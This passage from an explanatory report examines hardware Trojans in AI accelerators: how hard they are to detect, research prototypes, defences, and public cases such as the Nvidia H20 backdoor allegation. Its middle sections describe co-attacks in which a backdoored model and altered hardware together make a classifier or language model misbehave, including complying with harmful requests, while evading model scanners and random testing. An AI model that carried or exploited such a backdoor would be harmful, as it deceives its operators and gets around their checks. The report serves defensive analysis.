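The chance that such a check catches a Trojan depends on how much work the defender checks. If the defender rechecks a random 1% of results and the Trojan corrupts only one, the chance of catching it is 1%. The Trojan would have to corrupt 69 results for the chance to reach 50%. Google's engineers checked 1% of the running time of thousands of training jobs, which worked for defects because defective chips keep making mistakes. The known defective accelerators produced about one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checking, which the engineers consider frequent. A Trojan aimed at a single event might never be in the sample. Checking every important result would avoid this problem but take much more computation.

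None of these checks can detect a Trojan that leaks data and leaves the results correct.

### Three prototypes and the checks they faced

Researchers have built several Trojans for accelerators and often describe them as practically undetectable. Three studies give enough detail to show how far they tested this claim.

Warnecke and colleagues altered a commercial accelerator design on an FPGA so that it misread certain traffic signs. The change added 0.24% to the circuit without increasing running time, and accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal it. They conclude that only an analysis of the circuit itself could find the Trojan, and that such an analysis is not feasible in practice.

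The HAMLOCK attack divides the malicious behaviour between an image classifier and the accelerator that runs it, so neither part misbehaves alone. Two model backdoor scanners never flagged the altered classifier. Two tests of the complete system's inputs and outputs did little better than chance.

Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, extend this idea to language models. They report that tools for inspecting a hardware design did not reveal the Trojan, but they support this mostly by reasoning about how the tools work. In simulation, between 50,000 and 100,000 random inputs did not activate it.

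| | Warnecke and colleagues | HAMLOCK | Amgain, Paria and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the accelerator | Working design on an FPGA | Design for a 45 nm chip, not manufactured | Design for an FPGA |
| Added circuit | 0.24% | At most 0.10% of the area | 4 lookup tables and 6 flip-flops |
| Added power | None given | 0.00% to 3.39%, estimated | 0.07%, estimated |
| Scans of the model | Not needed, since the model was unchanged | Yes | Yes |
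| Random inputs to the hardware design | None reported | No | 50,000 to 100,000, simulated |
| Power, emission or imaging tests of a chip | No | No | No |

HAMLOCK concludes that its Trojan's physical traces are far below the noise floor, the level of ordinary variation. This conclusion is based on area and power estimates from design software, and nobody measured either on a chip. The researchers say they ran no hardware tests because they considered them impractical against their Trojan.

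The noise-floor claim is plausible for large accelerators, but it does not hold for every design in the study. The Trojan added an estimated 3.39% to the smallest accelerator's power. With the 2% spread between clean chips and the 5% false-positive rate used in the earlier example, measuring total power would catch about 52% of infected chips. On the largest accelerator, the same Trojan added about 0.01%, which this measurement would have no realistic chance of detecting.

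The study's figures for the language-model Trojan are also open to doubt. The number of lookup tables reportedly rose by four, from 232,998 to 233,002, but the share of the FPGA's tables in use rose from 25.78% to 25.82%, or roughly 360 tables, so one of the two figures must be wrong. The estimated power rose by 0.007 watts, which is 0.07% of the total but 0.9% of the power that depends on switching, because most of this FPGA's consumption is constant. A tester who separated switching power from constant power, for example by changing the clock frequency, would see a larger relative change, though 0.9% is still small compared with a 2% spread between chips.

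The random-input test is weak evidence of how well the Trojan is hidden. If none of 100,000 random inputs fires a trigger, the tester can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than about one random input in 33,000. Many of the simulated triggers in the test-generation studies were far rarer than that. The result does show that a short random test would be a poor way to find this Trojan.

The physical methods in the earlier sections give another reason to treat "undetectable" as an open question. Backscattering detected, in every measurement, a dormant trigger that took up 0.27% of an encryption circuit, although the trigger's inputs were switching constantly and the circuit was much smaller than an accelerator. Comparing a chip with its layout does not depend on the Trojan's share of the chip. HAMLOCK's larger Trojan would cover about 100 square micrometres. The Bochum team's software found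 all 16 single cells that it had to treat as additions.

That comparison needs a trusted layout, which doesn't exist if the designer or a supplier inserted the Trojan, as Warnecke and colleagues assume. A single microscope would also need years to image a large accelerator at the speed of the Bochum experiments. Warnecke and colleagues argue that a government might manage to dismantle and analyse one chip, but that the effort grows with every further sample.

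Comparing outputs looks more promising for the two Trojans that involve the model, because the altered model behaves normally on trusted hardware. HAMLOCK's classifier assigned at most 0.6% of the triggered images to the attacker's chosen class without the altered hardware, and between 93% and 100% with it. A defender who ran the same images on trusted and suspect hardware would see a difference for nearly every triggered image, but the sample would again have to include one.

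Some tests can also detect a triggered response when it happens. One of them, BEAT, was designed for backdoors that make a language model comply with harmful requests. When Amgain, Paria and colleagues tried one version of a Trojan on two models, BEAT detected 93% and 97% of the triggered inputs. With another version it detected only 5% to 12%, which is close to chance because the false-positive rate was set at 5%.

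Amgain, Paria and colleagues call for methods that verify the model and the hardware together. At present, a company may have one team or supplier scan the model and another inspect the chip, and both could correctly report finding nothing.

### Defences designed for accelerators

Sun and colleagues found that attacks on accelerators have received more attention than defences. Among the earlier proposals they list, one makes a Trojan more likely to activate during testing, another looks for suspicious triggers in the input images, and two monitor one type of processing element while the chip runs. They think most of these can fail if an attack combines hardware and software, so they regard monitoring during use as the last line of defence.

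The usual way to monitor a circuit is to do a calculation twice on separate hardware and compare the answers. Duplicating a whole accelerator would be too expensive, so Sun and colleagues looked for the parts where a Trojan would do the most damage. They designed accelerators for three small image classifiers, MobileNet V2, ShuffleNet V2 and GhostNet, and altered one kind of processing element at a time. The classifiers' accuracy on pictures of traffic signs fell most when they altered the elements that limit values to between 0 and 6, those that pick the largest value in a region, or those that choose the final answer.

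The first defence duplicates only the most important elements. It recovers quickly from an attack but enlarges the circuit by 6% to 10%. The second also repeats calculations at different times. Because the elements are so similar, it enlarges the circuit by only about 0.3%, but it takes longer to detect the Trojan.

The buyer of a finished accelerator cannot add either defence. Both react only after a Trojan has acted, and only in the parts that the designer chose to protect. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who joins during chip integration or manufacture and can make only small changes. A foundry that understood the design could try to alter the checking circuit as well, but it would have to change more of the chip.

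Warnecke and colleagues suggest that software could change the order in which it sends weights to the accelerator. This defence needs no new hardware and would stop their own Trojan from working, but it would not reveal the Trojan. They also consider publishing the complete design so that outsiders can check it, but a dishonest foundry could still manufacture something else.

### Evidence from manufactured accelerators

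Nobody appears to have published a test of a Trojan-detection method on a manufactured accelerator chip known to contain a Trojan. Warnecke and colleagues ran their altered design on an FPGA but did not measure its power or emissions or try to find the Trojan in it. The Bochum team examined manufactured chips that were not accelerators, and the backscattering and laser experiments used FPGAs with other circuits.

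The tests run on manufactured accelerators concern problems other than Trojans. Google's data on silent corruption cover large numbers of production chips, and the bit-exact comparison covers four Nvidia models. Both provide good evidence about whether a chip computes correctly on checked work. Neither included a chip with a known Trojan, so they give no detection rate for Trojans.

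## What is publicly known about chips in use

The public record on hardware Trojans in chips on sale consists mostly of suspicions. Nobody knows what is hidden in these chips the way researchers know what they have hidden in a test chip. Support for the suspicions ranges from technical findings that other laboratories can repeat, to official allegations, to press reports with anonymous sources.

### The Syrian radar, 2007

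In September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a building in eastern Syria that the US government later described as a nuclear reactor under construction. Syria's air-defence radar gave no warning. Sally Adee reported in *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (IEEE Spectrum, May 2008) that some observers suspected someone had temporarily disabled the radar by sending a code to a backdoor, a hidden means of access or control, in its ordinary commercial microprocessors.

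This is a press report of speculation, the weakest kind of evidence in the record. Nobody has published an examination of the radar's chips. The trade magazine Aviation Week reported a rival explanation in 2007 that needs no Trojan, which was that Israel had used electronic attack, possibly including a break-in to the air-defence network. Adee also reported an anonymous defence contractor's claim that a European chip maker had built a remote kill switch into its processors. The article did not name the company, so outsiders could not check the claim.

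### The undocumented function in a military-grade FPGA, 2012

The 2012 case has far better evidence. Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs examined the ProASIC3, an FPGA from the US company Actel, which Microsemi had bought in 2010. Its uses included military equipment, and customers could lock it to keep anyone from reading the design inside.

Without a netlist or layout, Skorobogatov and Woods used JTAG, the standard port for testing and programming chips, to look for commands that the chip accepted but its documentation did not mention. Some of these led to a function protected by a secret key, which they recovered by measuring a side channel. They reported in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* that anyone with the key and physical access to the chip could switch off the chip's protections and read or change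 its contents.

Microsemi replied that this was an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, and that it had disabled the facility in all the chips it shipped. It also said that entering the facility on a programmed chip required the customer's passcode. Robert Graham of the security firm Errata Security argued that leftover debugging functions are common and that there was no evidence of malice. The study did not show that a Chinese factory had added anything, though some early coverage blamed China.

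The access function is documented, but its purpose is still disputed. The same circuit can serve as a debugging feature or a backdoor, so further measurements would not settle whether it counts as a Trojan. If the key leaks, an owner who relies on the lock faces much the same risk either way.

Similarly, Philippe Teuwen of the French security company Quarkslab discovered in 2024 that contactless access cards with a chip from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics accept an undocumented command. The command works with a single key shared by every card of that model, and the reason for it is unknown.

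In both cases the chip responded differently to a hidden command than to a meaningless one, so an outsider could tell that the hidden command existed before finding the key. A trigger like the one in the adder example can't be detected this way, because a pair of numbers that nearly matches it produces an ordinary sum.

### The server boards, 2018

In October 2018, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported in Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* that Chinese military agents had arranged for factories to add tiny chips to server boards made for the US company Supermicro. They wrote that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and cited 17 unnamed people who confirmed parts of the story.

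Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. In December 2018, Supermicro told customers that an outside investigations firm had tested current and older boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second article in 2021, which Supermicro also disputed.

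The evidence for the Supermicro claim is a press report, and nobody has published an examination of an affected board. This lack of physical proof counts against the claim more than it does in the Syrian case, because an extra chip on a board is much easier to find than extra gates inside a chip, and many owners had Supermicro boards to check. The denials are not conclusive, since the report described an attack on selected customers, and tests of other customers' boards could miss it. Even if the report is right, the added chip would not be a Trojan in the sense used here, and checking every legitimate chip on the board against its layout would not reveal it.

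### Nvidia's H20, 2025

The main case involving AI chips is an official allegation about the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government allowed sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and hand over documents, according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*.

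The regulator gave two grounds, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Neither is a finding about the H20, because even if Nvidia could build such functions, that would not show that it put them in this chip. Geopolitechs adds that a summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and that the regulator had not opened a formal security review like the one the US memory maker Micron failed in 2023.

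Nvidia answered the same day that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. It later published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* attributes to Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber. The statement argues that hidden controls would help hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US introduced in 1993 and in which researchers found serious flaws. The risk of hacking is a good reason for a company not to build a backdoor. The statement also recommends independent validation, but it includes no test results for the H20.

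The pressure continued in August, when the account Yuyuan Tantian claimed that a hardware backdoor could allow "remote shutdown" and People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Chinese authorities also sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government work, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A government can discourage the use of a chip on suspicion alone, without proof that it contains a backdoor.

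Nobody appears to have published a technical examination of the H20 that supports or refutes the allegation, and the documents the regulator demanded are not public.

### US proposals for location checks

The regulator cited real tracking proposals. US Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced one of them, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025 to make smuggling easier to detect. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

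Foster, who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. He also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Their statements about tracking are the closest thing to outside support for the Chinese regulator's claim about what Nvidia's technology can do, but they concern capabilities that a future law might use.

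In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that customers can install to monitor their chips. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the software would come first to the newer Blackwell chips, which have better support for attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and condition. Nvidia told Wccftech that no feature in its GPUs allows the company or anyone else to disable them remotely.

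Industry's public and private positions may differ. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

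A House committee passed a version of the bill that month. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that this version would accept periodic on-site audits instead of location signals and let the Commerce Department choose the method. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 9 December 2026) reported that the annual defence bill had taken language from the act. Congress had not yet enacted it.

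A location check that a law requires and a manufacturer documents is not a Trojan. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports such checks, argues that they are neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, because the owner would control the software and it could not slow or stop the chip. Foster's next planned bill would go further by requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. A foreign buyer would know that such a chip contained one form of remote control and would have to work out whether it contained others.

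### What an outside buyer could test

A Chinese company or laboratory that bought several H20s but had no access to the design could run several types of test, but each would miss some kinds of Trojan.

| Test | What it could reveal | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trying undocumented commands on test ports | A hidden function that responds, as in 2012 | A function that stays silent without the exact code |
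| Monitoring network traffic and device logs | A chip or its software reporting its location | A function that sends nothing during the test |
| Comparing results with trusted software | Wrong results in the work checked | Data leaks, remote shutdown and unchecked work |
| Comparing power use or emissions between units | A unit that differs from the rest | A function present in every unit |
| Dismantling a chip and recovering its netlist | Extra logic, even if dormant | Logic whose purpose analysts misjudge |

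Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security recommended monitoring logs and traffic, according to Geopolitechs. Monitoring suits the specific allegation, because a chip can't report its location or be shut down remotely without outside communication. An owner can also keep the machine off outside networks, which would block commands sent over the internet but would not reveal a Trojan or stop one triggered by its own internal timer.

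The H20 belongs to the same generation as Nvidia's H100, so a laboratory could compare the two. Some differences would be legitimate, because Nvidia limited the H20's performance to meet the export rules. A match in everything else would be evidence against a function added only for China, but not against one that Nvidia puts in every chip.

Recovering the netlist would give the most information. The H20 has an area of around 800 mm², so at the Bochum team's speed, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours to image each layer, or about 51 years for fifteen layers. A government could afford a hundred microscopes, which would reduce this to about six months, though the H20's smaller features would add to the time. The analysts would then have to understand tens of billions of transistors, with no design to check them against.

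Inspectors would also have to examine the firmware, the built-in software that controls much of a GPU's operation. The firmware could contain a remote shutdown function even if the silicon looked normal, and the manufacturer can release a new version after the inspection.

### Why neither side can settle the dispute

Nvidia would deny that the chip had a backdoor whether or not it did. The denial could also be sincere but wrong, because an employee, a supplier or the foundry might have added one without the company's knowledge.

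The regulator could prove the allegation by publishing a command that shuts down an H20, so that other laboratories could repeat the test. It has not done so, which is some evidence against the allegation, though a government might prefer to keep such a discovery secret. The regulator also had reasons other than evidence to raise the alarm, since the Ministry of State Security was urging sensitive users to switch to Chinese chips.

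Nvidia cannot offer an equivalent demonstration. It could give the regulator its source code and layouts, but the regulator would still have to search them for a function that Nvidia might have disguised. Nvidia would also be giving its most valuable trade secrets to a government that supports its competitors.

### What government programmes have published

The US Department of Defense began buying sensitive chips through a "trusted foundry" arrangement with IBM in 2004. This arrangement vets the manufacturer but does not test the finished chips for Trojans. DARPA's TRUST programme, which began in 2007, funded research on Trojan detection. DARPA's later SHIELD programme aimed to put a tiny authentication chip inside the packages of other parts. This addresses the substitution of parts, but a genuine part can still contain a Trojan.

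IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, set the most relevant public target for inspection. It asked teams in its RAVEN programme to image and reconstruct every layer of one square centimetre of a 10 nm chip in under 25 days. At that speed, a chip the size of the H20 would take about 200 days. Nobody appears to have published a demonstration at that speed.

The Pentagon's Joint Federated Assurance Center coordinates hardware checks across the armed services. In 2022 the National Security Agency published the centre's guidance on FPGAs, including a catalogue of threats. These programmes have published much about methods and risks, but they do not appear to have disclosed how many chips in service they have dismantled or what they found.

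Governments have been more open about counterfeits than about Trojans. In 2012 the US Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the defence supply chain, involving more than a million parts. Many counterfeits are old chips with new markings, which an ordinary laboratory can recognise, so we can learn little about Trojans from the committee's success in finding them.

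### What the lack of confirmed cases supports

The lack of a confirmed Trojan in a commercial product suggests that few exist only if someone would probably have found and reported them. If each infected chip design had a 50% chance of public exposure, five such designs would produce at least one confirmed case about 97% of the time, so having no confirmed cases would suggest that Trojans are very rare.

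The chance that an infected design is publicly exposed could be much lower. If someone dismantles one design in ten, recognises a Trojan half the time and publishes one discovery in five, the chance is 1%. With 300 infected designs, there would then be about a 5% chance that the public had heard of none of them. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

Two other considerations suggest that Trojans are rare. Attackers can often get what they want by exploiting software flaws, which costs less and is easier to deny. A foundry caught altering its customers' designs could also lose its business. Both considerations apply less to a government that wants lasting access to one important target, so they are stronger evidence that Trojans are rare in ordinary products than in military equipment.

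The history of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, shows how long a deliberate weakness in a product can stay secret. The CIA and West German intelligence bought the company in 1970 and sold machines with deliberately weakened encryption to governments around the world. Some customers had doubts, and the company denied wrongdoing. The full story became public only in 2020, when the Washington Post and two European broadcasters reported on the agencies' internal histories. The weakness was in the encryption method rather than in added circuitry, but the customers were outside buyers who owned the machines and had reason to be suspicious, and most went on using them.
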